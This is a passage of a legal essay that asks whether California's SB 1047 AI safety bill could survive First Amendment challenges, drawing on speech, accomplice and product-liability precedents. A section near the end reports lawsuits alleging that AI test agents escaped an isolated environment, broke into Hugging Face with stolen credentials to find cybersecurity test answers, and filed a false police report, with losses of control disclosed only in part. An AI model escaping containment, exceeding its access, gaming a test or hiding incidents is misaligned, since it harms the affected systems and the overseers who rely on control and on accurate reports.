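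The Court ruled 6–3 against the Project. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that even peaceful help could free a group's resources for violence and make the group look more legitimate. Defenders of SB 1047 can argue that if the government may forbid lessons in petitioning the United Nations, a state may surely discourage lessons in making weapons of mass destruction.

The Court also rejected a complaint that the law was too vague. The statute defines training as teaching a "specific skill" rather than "general knowledge", and expert advice as advice drawn from specialized knowledge. The Court found that a person of ordinary intelligence would understand how these terms applied to the Project's plans, according to extracts from the opinion in *United States of America, Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, part of the International Committee of the Red Cross's casebook. SB 1047's phrase "precise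 instructions" draws a similar line, so the decision gives the bill's defenders some answer to the charge of vagueness, but it does not help them with "materially enable", which the bill leaves undefined.

The decision has limits as a precedent for SB 1047. Cole (2013), who argued the case for the Project, writes that the Court sided unanimously with his clients on the standard of review. The government had claimed that the law regulated only conduct and needed to pass only intermediate scrutiny. The justices held that the law, as applied to the Project, penalized speech for its content and had to pass a more demanding test, which a majority then found that it did. Gorsuch described *Holder* in the same way in *Chiles*. The Court also drew what Pochon (2013) calls a "hard line" around independent advocacy, so people could still speak in a group's favor on their own. And Roberts deferred heavily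 to the federal government's judgment on national security and foreign affairs. A state attorney general suing a software company could not expect as much deference.

### The fallback argument of three law professors

Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein, who teach law at Houston, Fordham and Minnesota, brought these precedents into the debate in June 2024, while the bill was before the Assembly. In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, they mainly argued that a model's output is not any human being's expression. Even if a court disagreed and found some expressive component, they added, the Supreme Court has long allowed restrictions on speech that it considers very dangerous or of low social value, such as speech integral to criminal conduct and speech that materially assists foreign terrorists. They thought the hazardous capabilities in SB 1047 "would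 almost certainly fall into one of those categories."

They disagreed among themselves about whether the bill was good policy, so they were not writing to campaign for or against it. But the fallback argument takes up only part of one paragraph, and it is less secure than "almost certainly" suggests. *Holder* upheld a particular law after demanding scrutiny; it did not create a category of unprotected speech. It shows that such a law can pass the test, but California would still have had to show that its own law was narrowly tailored.

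The other category depends on the speaker's connection to a crime, which a dangerous subject alone does not establish. A microbiology lecture and a briefing for a poisoner might share some sentences, but only the briefing is integral to a murder. A model has its capabilities before anyone asks it a question, so Salib and colleagues' argument was stronger for a model that has given detailed help to an actual attacker than for one that merely could.

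The bill's defenders had a second, less discussed fallback, which was to argue for intermediate scrutiny. Courts apply that standard to rules about things that both express ideas and perform functions, such as source code that people use to get around copyright protection. The argument would have helped California mostly in cases about releasing the model's files. It fits poorly with a penalty over instructions that someone read.

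### Aiding and abetting inside the bill

The bill's own clause on crimes by a model extended to "the solicitation or aiding and abetting of such a crime", according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). A model could have fallen under the clause just by sending messages that recruited people for a sabotage plot or coached them through one.

The legislature thus accepted the defenders' premise that help in words can be as culpable as help in deeds. But it applied that premise to the model and left the developer with a duty of reasonable care. The clause covered crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, so a court would have had to ask what state of mind a human who did the same things would have had. The clause did not require the developer to have had any such state of mind. The developer would have been liable for failing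 to prevent a machine from doing what an accomplice does, whereas a human accomplice is liable for choosing to help.

### A book for criminals and a tool for everyone

Luttig thought a jury could infer Paladin's purpose even without its concessions, because the text described the book as "an instruction book on murder" and encouraged readers to commit murder, Paladin sold it mainly through a specialist catalogue, and it had no believable use apart from murder. A chatbot is different in all these respects. Its maker sells it for programming, homework and letters, and very few of its millions of customers are planning an attack. Luttig deliberately left aside published instructions for activities that are lawful, or lawful in some circumstances, a category that would include most instructions in biology and computer security.

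The defenders can reply that *Hit Man* should be compared with the harmful answer. Complete instructions for a mass-casualty weapon may have almost as few innocent uses as *Hit Man* did. Luttig also rejected Paladin's claim that speech can lose protection only if its sole value is in helping with a particular wrong. He let the suit go ahead even though the families had conceded that the company sought lawful customers too. But a publisher chooses each book it sells, while an AI developer releases a general tool and may never have seen the harmful answer or wanted the tool to give it.

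The way a model delivers information, by contrast, favors the defenders. The defendant in *United States v. Freeman* (1985) had counseled tax evasion at seminars. The Ninth Circuit held that the jury should have considered the First Amendment on the charges based on his general remarks about unfair tax laws, but did not need to on the charges that he had directly helped people prepare false returns. A model's answer goes to one person and addresses that person's problem, so it is more like the help with the returns than the general remarks.

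Professionals who give individual advice can also be liable for carelessness. Gorsuch accepted in *Chiles* that malpractice suits leave "breathing room" for protected speech, because the plaintiff must prove an injury caused by a breach of duty. A claim under SB 1047 for damages after an attack would have been fairly similar. The bill's civil penalty would have left less breathing room, since it also applied to violations that created an imminent risk to the public without injuring anyone. An accomplice to a crime is also normally liable only if somebody commits or attempts the crime.

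Accomplices also tend to know whom they are helping. The Humanitarian Law Project knew which groups it wanted to advise. Paladin did not know Perry's plans, but the Fourth Circuit let the suit proceed because the company conceded that it had meant to help whichever murderers bought the book. An AI developer usually knows as little about an individual user as Paladin knew about Perry, but it does not intend to help criminals.

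This can change when a company runs the model on its own computers. If its monitoring staff read that a customer is planning an attack and the company keeps serving him, it is close to being an ordinary accomplice. A company that lets the public download its model never sees users' conversations with it. SB 1047 imposed the same duty of reasonable care in both cases, and many of its requirements applied before the model had any users.

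### What Paladin conceded

The most serious difference is that Paladin's lawyers conceded that their client had intended to help murderers. Luttig returned to this concession repeatedly and used it to answer the news organizations that feared for books, films and reporting. He wrote that publishers almost never intend a reader to commit a crime, and that almost nobody could prove it if they did. Paladin took the concession back when it could, denying in its petition to the Supreme Court that it had known or intended that anyone would use the book to kill, the Los Angeles Times reported.

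The families' lawyers also described the case as unique for this reason. Paladin's lawyer feared that courts would extend the decision, and a Louisiana appeals court did cite it in letting a shooting victim sue Oliver Stone over his film *Natural Born Killers*. That suit later failed for lack of evidence that Stone had intended to incite violence.

Under SB 1047, a developer could be liable without intending harm or knowing that it was coming. It could have breached its duties by testing carelessly or installing weak safeguards, even while sincerely trying to stop its model from helping anyone build a weapon. In *Rice*, Luttig suggested that the First Amendment may in some contexts bar liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that someone could misuse information, though he was thinking of publishers with large general audiences and did not need to decide the point. If he was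 right, and if a court treated a developer as such a publisher, *Rice* would count against the bill in cases where the developer was accused only of carelessness.

The case did not settle whether carelessness could be enough for liability. The families had also sued Paladin for negligence and strict liability (liability without fault). Luttig left those claims for the trial court to consider first, and the parties settled before any jury could hear them.

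## The case that it was ordinary product-safety law

Negligence and strict liability are the usual claims against the maker of a faulty car or ladder. SB 1047's supporters relied on this body of law far more than on the law of accomplices because it does not depend on what a company intended. A carmaker does not intend crashes or promise that there will be none, but it must still test its brakes, fit seat belts and repair the faults it finds. If it fails to do so and someone dies as a result, it is liable. Supporters could argue that SB 1047 required no more of companies whose products might help to kill thousands of people.

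A carmaker's duty also covers harm from crashes caused by someone else's bad driving. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on collision had driven the steering column of a Chevrolet Corvair into the driver's head. General Motors argued that cars are not made for collisions. The Eighth Circuit held that collisions are foreseeable, so a manufacturer must take reasonable care to limit the injuries they cause. By the same reasoning, a developer that can foresee some users wanting weapons should design its model to limit the harm those users could do.

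The comparison is weaker for deliberate crime than for bad driving. After a gunman killed eight people in a San Francisco office tower in 1993, survivors and relatives sued the company that made two of his pistols. The California Supreme Court ruled for the company in *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001) because a state statute barred suits claiming that a gun's dangers outweighed its benefits. The legislature repealed the statute the next year, but in 2005 Congress protected gun makers nationwide from most suits over crimes committed with their guns. Legislatures have thus both allowed and restricted suits against manufacturers for what criminals do with their products. California could make AI developers liable for what criminals do with their models, unless the First Amendment prevented it.

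### Whether the liability was new

In July 2024 Senator Wiener replied to criticism from Andreessen Horowitz and the startup accelerator Y Combinator in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer under "existing, longstanding tort law". He called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow". Only the Attorney General could sue, only over the largest models, and only if a developer had failed to test for or reduce catastrophic risk and a catastrophe had followed. Two months later, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) similarly described the bill as mostly a clarification of existing law.

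Wiener's last condition did not match the bill. According to Brookings, before the August amendments the Attorney General could have sued over careless safety practices even if no harm had occurred. The final text still did not require a catastrophe for a penalty.

Without the bill, a victim who could sue would still have had to persuade a court that the developer owed a duty to a stranger whom a criminal had attacked, that it had been careless, and that its carelessness had caused the injury. In 2024 courts had barely considered these questions for chatbots. The bill would have settled the first by imposing the duty.

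Andreessen Horowitz answered in August that the bill did create new liability. It argued that contracts between developers and users already limit what people can recover, and it cited a California rule against negligence claims for purely economic losses that a contract covers. The rule gives a developer little protection against the victims of a weapon, who have suffered bodily injury and have no contract with the developer. It matters more for cyberattacks. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state supreme court refused to let businesses recover income they lost when a huge gas leak drove their customers out of the neighborhood, because the leak had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property. An attack that cut off a city's power would leave many firms in the same position, but SB 1047 would have let the state sue.

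The firm also objected to yearly reviews, outside audits, the lack of standard tests for auditors, penalties tied to the cost of training, and court orders to shut down or delete a model. The August amendments removed deletion as a named remedy, but the rest of the complaint was largely accurate. Although the bill's standard of care was old, many of its enforcement mechanisms were new. An ordinary negligence suit comes after an injury and does not require the defendant to hire an auditor.

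Supporters also argued that the duties were modest because many leading laboratories had already agreed to similar testing in voluntary commitments to the White House. They made this point in *Setting the Record Straight*, their reply to House Democrats who opposed the bill. An industry's existing practice is good evidence of reasonable care in a negligence case, although courts can find a whole industry careless.

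A rule's age does little to show that it satisfies the First Amendment. Libel law was far older than the United States when the Supreme Court limited it in *New York Times v. Sullivan*. A rule that applies to everybody is somewhat easier to defend. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Court let a political consultant sue two newspapers that had promised him anonymity and then printed his name, because the law on broken promises applied to everybody and burdened the press only incidentally. Negligence law also applies to everybody, but SB 1047 applied only to the builders of very large AI models, so California could not have relied on *Cohen* as easily as a victim bringing an ordinary negligence suit. Still, the bill identified those companies by computing power and cost, which are unrelated to any message.

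### How a design claim works

Product law recognizes three kinds of defect: a mistake in making one item, a dangerous design that affects every item, and a missing warning. A model that will help anyone plan an attack would fall under dangerous design, because every copy behaves in much the same way.

California's leading case on defective design is *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), about a construction loader that had no roll bar or seat belt. The state supreme court held that a manufacturer is liable if the injured person shows that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The manufacturer is also liable if the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, unless it can prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. To weigh them, a jury considers how grave and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have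 cost, and how much less useful it would have made the product.

For a model, the safer design might have involved removing some material from the training data, training the model to refuse some requests, or limiting its most dangerous abilities to verified researchers. The drawbacks would include the loss of useful answers for biologists and security engineers. Weighing these drawbacks against the added safety is harder when anyone can download the model, since users can remove its safeguards. Brookings noted in 2024 that a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore find that releasing a dangerous model in this way was careless, whatever safeguards it had at the start.

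Under strict liability, the jury judges the product itself. SB 1047 mostly used negligence, a milder standard under which the jury judges the company's conduct. The bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" was closer to a judgment on the product.

The product comparison also partly answers Andrew Ng's complaint that nobody holds the maker of an electric motor responsible for a guided bomb. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it took a substantial part in creating the dangerous combination. Under this rule, the motor maker would usually not be liable. SB 1047 drew a similar line with the phrase "materially enable" and with its exclusion for other software to which the model had added nothing material.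 The similarity suggests that courts would have had some experience to draw on in interpreting "materially enable," which the bill did not define.

### The mushroom guide and the flight charts

Information has been the main exception to product liability. The *Restatement*, an influential summary of American law by judges, lawyers and scholars, defines a product as tangible personal property. It also includes other things, such as electricity, if people distribute and use them in a similar way. Courts have generally treated a book's paper and binding as a product, but not its contents.

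*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) is the best-known example. Two mushroom hunters became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat. Putnam had bought copies from a British publisher and distributed them in the United States, but had not written or edited the book. The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, ruled for Putnam. Judge Joseph Sneed wrote that product liability law "is geared to the tangible world" and that liability without fault could deter people from sharing ideas. He also rejected the negligence claim, holding that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of its books. He added that if the court were tempted to create such a duty, the "gentle tug of the First Amendment" would remind it of the social cost.

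The mushroom hunters' best argument came from a series of cases against Jeppesen, a publisher of charts for pilots. In *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981), the Ninth Circuit accepted a finding that the company's chart for Las Vegas was defective, after an airliner crashed on its approach to the airport. The chart's words and numbers were all correct, but its drawings of the approach from above and from the side seemed to share a scale when they did not. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the same court held Jeppesen liable for a chart based on a faulty landing procedure, even though the government had devised it. A California appeals court applied strict liability in *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen* (1985) to a chart that left out the highest hill near an airport.

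Sneed accepted these rulings but distinguished the charts from the mushroom encyclopedia. He called charts "highly technical tools" and compared them to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. He added that computer software that failed to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

A model resembles the mushroom guide when it explains a laboratory method that the user must then understand and apply. It is more like a pilot's chart when it designs a molecule, writes working attack software or runs laboratory equipment, because the user can rely on the result without following the reasoning. This second kind of help probably matters more for weapons and cyberattacks, since it replaces skill that the user lacks. Defenders of SB 1047 therefore have a plausible argument that *Winter* does not apply, at least to models that do technical work.

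The mushroom hunters and the airlines, however, complained that the information had misled the people who relied on it, whereas a model that helps a poisoner gives him accurate information and other people suffer. In Sneed's terms, the software has produced a correct result. Its fault would be more like that of the loader in *Barker*, which lifted loads well but lacked a roll bar. The defenders therefore have to argue that a model's refusals are safety equipment and that the developer should have built in more of them.

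*Winter* was also mainly about what judges should do without guidance from a legislature. Sneed saw nothing in a publisher's role that created a duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes, but a legislature can create duties that judges have declined to create. California could have created one for AI developers, though it would still have been bound by the First Amendment, which the court mentioned in *Winter* without deciding how far its protection would have extended.

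### Speed filters, notifications and chatbots

The strongest modern precedent for separating design from content is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). In 2017 three young men died when their car hit a tree in Wisconsin at about 113 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat's "Speed Filter", which showed a user's speed on a photo or video. The parents of two of the men sued Snap for negligent design, alleging that Snap knew many users thought the app would reward them for recording a speed above 100 miles an hour.

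Snap relied on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from being treated as the publishers of other people's content. The Ninth Circuit rejected this defense, holding that the duty to design a reasonably safe product is separate from a publisher's duties, and that Snap could have met it without monitoring or changing its users' posts. The next year, in *Maynard v. Snapchat*, another case about the same filter, the Georgia Supreme Court held that a manufacturer's duty can extend to foreseeable misuse, including deliberate misuse by someone other than the victim. Neither ruling decided how the First Amendment applies to design claims, so *Lemmon* helps the case for SB 1047 mainly by its method, in which the court looked at whether the company could have removed the danger while leaving the content alone.

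Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees thousands of federal claims that social media companies addicted young people, applied a similar method to the First Amendment in 2023, going through the apps feature by feature. She let claims about weak parental controls and age checks proceed because better controls would not require the companies to change what they published. But she held that the First Amendment barred the claim that the companies timed and grouped notifications of their own content to keep children hooked. Meta settled with state attorneys general in August 2026, and the settlement produced no ruling on the point.

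Fewer rulings concern chatbots. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let claims against Character Technologies proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. OpenAI is now contesting suits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, and these suits are closer to the problem SB 1047 addressed. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* describes a later motion against three suits, in which the company said that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information. A plaintiff whose husband died in the attack has replied that OpenAI cannot hide behind the First Amendment, according to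 Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If the court reaches these arguments, its answers will bear directly on whether a duty like SB 1047's could apply to a model that only produces text.

### When the defect is what the model says

Opponents can object that *Lemmon* does not fit a chatbot that teaches weapon-making. Snap could remove the speedometer and leave every message alone. But nobody can explain what is wrong with the chatbot without referring to what it teaches, and the obvious repair is to make it stop teaching it. *Barker*'s balancing test would make this problem worse, because a jury would have to weigh the usefulness of a set of answers against the danger they created. That is close to the weighing that the Supreme Court rejected in *United States v. Stevens*.

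Defenders of SB 1047 reply that most of what it required was conduct, not speech. A developer could secure its model against theft, build a way to shut it down, test it, keep records and hire auditors without changing any of the model's answers. It could also check who its customers were and watch for signs that one of them was planning an attack. A chemical supplier might take the same kinds of measures, and the state could have punished a developer for neglecting them whether or not its model ever produced dangerous output.

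The reply is convincing for some of these duties and weaker for others. Security against theft has nothing to do with expression. Testing comes closer, since it would involve checking whether the model gave dangerous answers, but states have long been able to require companies to investigate the risks of what they sell. Making a company publish its safety protocol raises a separate problem of compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech. A plan for testing whether a model can help make weapons is less political, so California would have had a better chance of defending a requirement to publish one.

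Access controls and refusals are the hardest to describe as pure conduct, because both keep information from people. If a developer's only fault was letting its model answer a question, a court would have to decide whether the answer should have been available, and to whom. Defenders can reply that the company's fault was omitting a safeguard and that it never chose the words, but *Winter* protected a publisher that had not chosen the words either and had distributed the book without checking it.

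The method in *Lemmon* therefore divides the cases SB 1047 covered into two groups. If thieves stole a badly guarded model, or a model attacked a power company during a careless test, the developer could have met its duty without changing any of the model's answers to users. If a model gave a user instructions for building a weapon, the developer's most useful precaution would usually have been to withhold those instructions. Product-safety law describes the bill well in the first two situations but leaves the free-speech question open in the third.

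### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California has since brought the kind of case that best fits the product analogy. In July 2026, AI agents using experimental OpenAI models escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. (An agent is a system that uses a model and other software to carry out tasks with little supervision.) Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the intrusion, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

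The state relies on two old, general laws, neither written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices, repay money it improperly obtained, and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The state's allegations include "the known testing of a dangerous product without oversight", as quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), though Bonta is not bringing a product liability claim.

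The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to take proper care. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, after deliberately leaving out or removing safeguards that its public models have. The company also allegedly ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, broke its own internal policies, and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua also reports an allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

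No court has ruled on these allegations. But nearly all of them are about how OpenAI ran its tests, and a judge could decide those without evaluating anything a model told a user. The exception is the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. That claim concerns the company's own speech about its business, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements.

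OpenAI did not raise free speech in its first public response. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes company spokesman Drew Pusateri as saying that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and that the suit seemed to single it out over something every major laboratory had found. That is an argument about reasonable care, since it compares OpenAI with the rest of its industry. The company could still raise a constitutional defense in court, but that would be difficult for agents that, by OpenAI's own account, used stolen credentials to enter another company's servers.

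The suit supports Wiener's claim that California could hold developers responsible without SB 1047, but it also shows what the bill would have added. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, though courts can count violations in ways that produce far larger sums. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a single first violation would have been at least $10 million for a model trained from scratch. But the bill's ban on unreasonably risky models did not apply to their use in training and evaluation, where the Hugging Face attack began, so the state would have had to rely on the bill's other duties, such as guarding against misuse before training and following a written safety protocol.

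Other plaintiffs have taken similar routes. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. It alleges incidents including unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report that an agent sent to the Philadelphia police. Agents can also do harm with words, as in the alleged false report, although the state may punish people for lying to the police. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Iowa added a separate count over the testing of agents. Suing over safety promises lets a state avoid much of the dispute over a chatbot's answers, because the statements at issue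 come from the company's marketing.

California's AB 316, which Newsom signed in October 2025, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil suit that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to the law firm O'Melveny's client note *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025). A Ninth Circuit ruling of August 2026 took a similar approach to federal hacking law. As Mike Masnick described it in a post on Techdirt's *negligence* page, the court held that an AI agent does not itself "access" a computer in the legal sense. A person does, and the difficulty is working out which person.

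AB 316 removes a defense but does not create a new duty. A plaintiff must still show that the defendant was careless or otherwise at fault, and the defendant may still argue that its actions did not cause the harm. The act also does not affect any First Amendment defense, since a state statute cannot take away a constitutional right.

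## Whether a model's output is anyone's speech

AB 316 keeps a developer from blaming its model for an injury, but the developer may still want to defend the model's words as speech. In the publisher cases, a person had written the article, song or film. A chatbot's answer has no such author, since the company's employees have usually never seen it and the user asked because he did not know it. If a chatbot's answer is nobody's speech, most of the free-speech objection to SB 1047 fails before a court has to consider what the developer intended.

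A company can still be responsible for something it did not write. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Support and Co-Sponsorship of AB 316* (2025) compares the developer of a harmful AI system to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who cannot shift the blame to the dog. The owner is responsible for the bite, even though people don't treat the dog's barking as the owner's speech.

### The argument that nobody is speaking

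Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein based their June 2024 defense of the bill on the argument that a general chatbot's output is not a communication from one human to another. Some software does express what its maker thinks, they wrote, such as a video game that tells a story. But companies build general chatbots to produce text on almost any subject, including ideas that neither the company nor the user has ever had. ChatGPT can accurately describe the mating behavior of the western corn rootworm, an insect about which OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing. It can name Paul as the best Beatle even if the user and everyone at OpenAI disagree. For much the same reason, Salib and colleagues rejected the claim that a model's weights are speech.

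They wrote that some restrictions on AI would be unconstitutional, such as a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government. But they classed a model as a tool for composing and refining human expression, and courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to laws about such tools. They thought SB 1047 would pass because preventing catastrophes is an important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas, and because a law can survive this test without being the least restrictive one possible. They compared the bill to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. California could still have lost if it had rejected developers' safety paperwork without reading it, or set standards it knew nobody could meet.

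They analyzed the version the Senate passed in May, which relied on the hazardous-capability test that the legislature later dropped. Their reasoning also applies to the final text, which still banned the release of unreasonably risky models.

Salib (2024) developed the argument at length in a law review article, *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, where he considered everyone who might count as the speaker. At the time, he was an adviser to the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm co-sponsored SB 1047.

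Salib first argued that a model's output is not the developer's speech. Training can give a model certain values, knowledge or a style, but it cannot make the output convey a message the developer has chosen. He compared this to raising a child. If a mother teaches her daughter to be kind, and the girl says she loves an aunt whom the mother dislikes, the mother has not expressed love for the aunt. He argued that the output is not the user's speech either, because people ask a chatbot for something they do not already have, as they might ask a friend.

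The model cannot be the protected speaker either, because the Constitution gives no speech rights to machines. It also gives none to foreigners abroad, and a federal appeals court declined to extend them to a talking cat. Companies sometimes talk as if their models had such rights. According to the Children's Advocacy Institute, the maker of one companion chatbot described moderating its output as "censorship" of its "AI's language and thoughts". Salib's last candidate was the corporation itself. He argued that corporations have speech rights only because the people who make them up do, so a company cannot claim protection for words that none of those people said.

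In Salib's account, this leaves output as either a tool for speech or something like the speech of a foreigner abroad, who has no First Amendment rights but whose American listeners do. Either way, he argued, the government has more room to regulate output than it has to regulate a human's speech.

Salib's argument that model outputs are not protected speech mattered less for SB 1047 than for the broader safety laws he had in mind. He thought effective laws would need a "buffer zone", with legal consequences when a model helped make tear gas or rat poison, because developers cannot control their models precisely enough to block only the worst answers. He doubted that such a law could survive strict scrutiny, but thought that one limited to the most dangerous instructions might. SB 1047 was closer to the narrower law, since its definition of critical harm covered only mass casualties and harms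 of similar gravity. The bill could therefore have survived in some cases even if a court had treated a model's answers as fully protected speech.

Other scholars reach Salib's conclusion for different reasons. Two Stanford law graduates argue that speech requires "speech certainty". As Columbia Journalism Review explains it, a person speaks only if he knows what he said when he said it, and no developer knows what a chatbot has said when it answers. According to an article in Lawfare, David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that models produce no speech because they don't intend to communicate.

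### The argument that developers and users are speaking

A year before the bill, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, compared an AI company to a newspaper publisher. The company chooses training data and uses human feedback to favor some answers over others so that its replies are reliable, much as a publisher hires reporters and sets procedures to produce reliable news. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), filed in a case about a chatbot, went further and called a model the "product and transmitter of its developer's expression". It added that users contribute their own expression through their prompts.

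FIRE's best precedent on developers is *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995). The Supreme Court held that the organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade could exclude a group whose message they did not want to include, because choosing the marchers was itself expressive. The Court said it did not matter that the organizers had admitted almost everyone else and had no single message of their own, and gave abstract painting as an example of protected expression without an easily stated message. This weakens Salib's argument, which relies heavily on the lack of a chosen message.

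Volokh and colleagues were less sure than FIRE. They worried that their newspaper comparison would extend protection too far, since a company's hiring and firing decisions also influence what it publishes, and the First Amendment presumably does not protect all of them. They also admitted that a model generates some text its makers never contemplated. They called the question of developers' rights hard and thought courts might never need to answer it.

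The developer's claim is weakest for the answers that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Leading companies train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons. If a user gets around that training, it would be odd for the company to call the answer its own message, since the company tried to stop it. It would also be risky, because claiming authorship of instructions for a poisoner would put the company closer to the position of Paladin Press.

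FIRE also argued that a chatbot's output could not defame anyone unless it was speech. Several people have sued AI companies over false statements that chatbots made about them, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in one of these suits in May 2025. But courts can treat a chatbot's answer as a statement without deciding that anyone has a constitutional right to make it. Similarly, a foreigner who writes a libelous letter from abroad has made a defamatory statement, although he has no First Amendment rights.

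Users have a better claim to be speakers when they ask a model to draft a letter or research an article. Volokh and colleagues compared this to filming the police in public, which several appeals courts protect because people can later show the film to others. The comparison doesn't help someone who wants instructions to follow, such as a person making a weapon with a model's help, because that person isn't preparing to say anything.

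### How far the right to listen reaches

Volokh and colleagues relied mainly on the rights of the people who read a model's answers. They noted that readers may learn a great deal from Aristotle, although the dead have no constitutional rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made the Post Office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court held that the law burdened the addressee's First Amendment rights, and it did not ask whether the foreign senders had any.

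*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls this perhaps the most compelling argument for protecting model output, but questions it on the ground that a person can hear a tree fall in a forest without the crash being speech. The example is weaker than it looks, because a chatbot's answer is in a language the reader understands. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about pharmacies' sales records, the Supreme Court described creating and sharing information as speech, though nobody had compiled the records to express an opinion.

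Salib accepted that listeners have rights, but argued that those rights are weak when the speaker has none. He relied on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) and *Pell v. Procunier* (1974). In *Mandel*, American academics had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak at Stanford, and the Attorney General refused to let him into the country. The Supreme Court acknowledged the academics' interest in hearing Mandel but upheld the refusal because the government had given a legitimate reason for it. In *Pell*, the Court let California bar journalists from choosing which prisoners to interview, after prison officials had found that press attention made some inmates too influential. Salib read *Lamont* as a case about forcing people to reveal an interest in communism.

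Salib's reading of these cases is probably too favorable to the government. The opinion in *Lamont* rests expressly on the addressee's rights. Courts have since used *Mandel* mainly in disputes over visas and entry to the country, and they give prison officials unusual latitude. The law professor Cass Sunstein has argued that *Mandel* has little bearing on listeners in general. Salib replied that a 1945 deportation case, *Bridges v. Wixon*, strongly protected a foreign union organizer who was already in the United States, so immigration alone cannot explain the result in *Mandel*. But in *Mandel* the Supreme Court let the government exclude a man for his political opinions. If the same rule applied to chatbots, it might permit the ban on criticizing the government that Salib and his co-authors said courts should strike down. Salib conceded that courts might not follow *Mandel* that far.

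Even a strong right to listen would do little for a person who wants a weapon. If a human tutor may go to prison for knowingly helping a poisoner, the poisoner cannot object that he had a right to the lesson. For the right to receive information, FIRE's opinion article quoted *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protected a man who kept obscene films at home. In a footnote to that decision, the Court declined to give an opinion on laws against possessing other kinds of material, such as national defense information that could be used to injure the United States.

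Vaccine researchers, students, journalists and others who might ask the same question have a stronger claim. A developer can rarely be sure who is asking. If it withholds the answer from everyone to stop the poisoner, a researcher loses information she had good reason to want, and a court would take her interest seriously.

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) suggests how a state might handle this problem. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. Adults have a right to see this material and minors do not, but the Court treated the burden on adults as incidental and applied only intermediate scrutiny. California could have argued that checking who wants detailed answers about dangerous pathogens burdens honest researchers in the same incidental way. But courts have long allowed states to keep sexual material from children, and they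 have recognized no similar rule for dangerous technical knowledge. Checking a visitor's age is also far easier than checking a user's intentions.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

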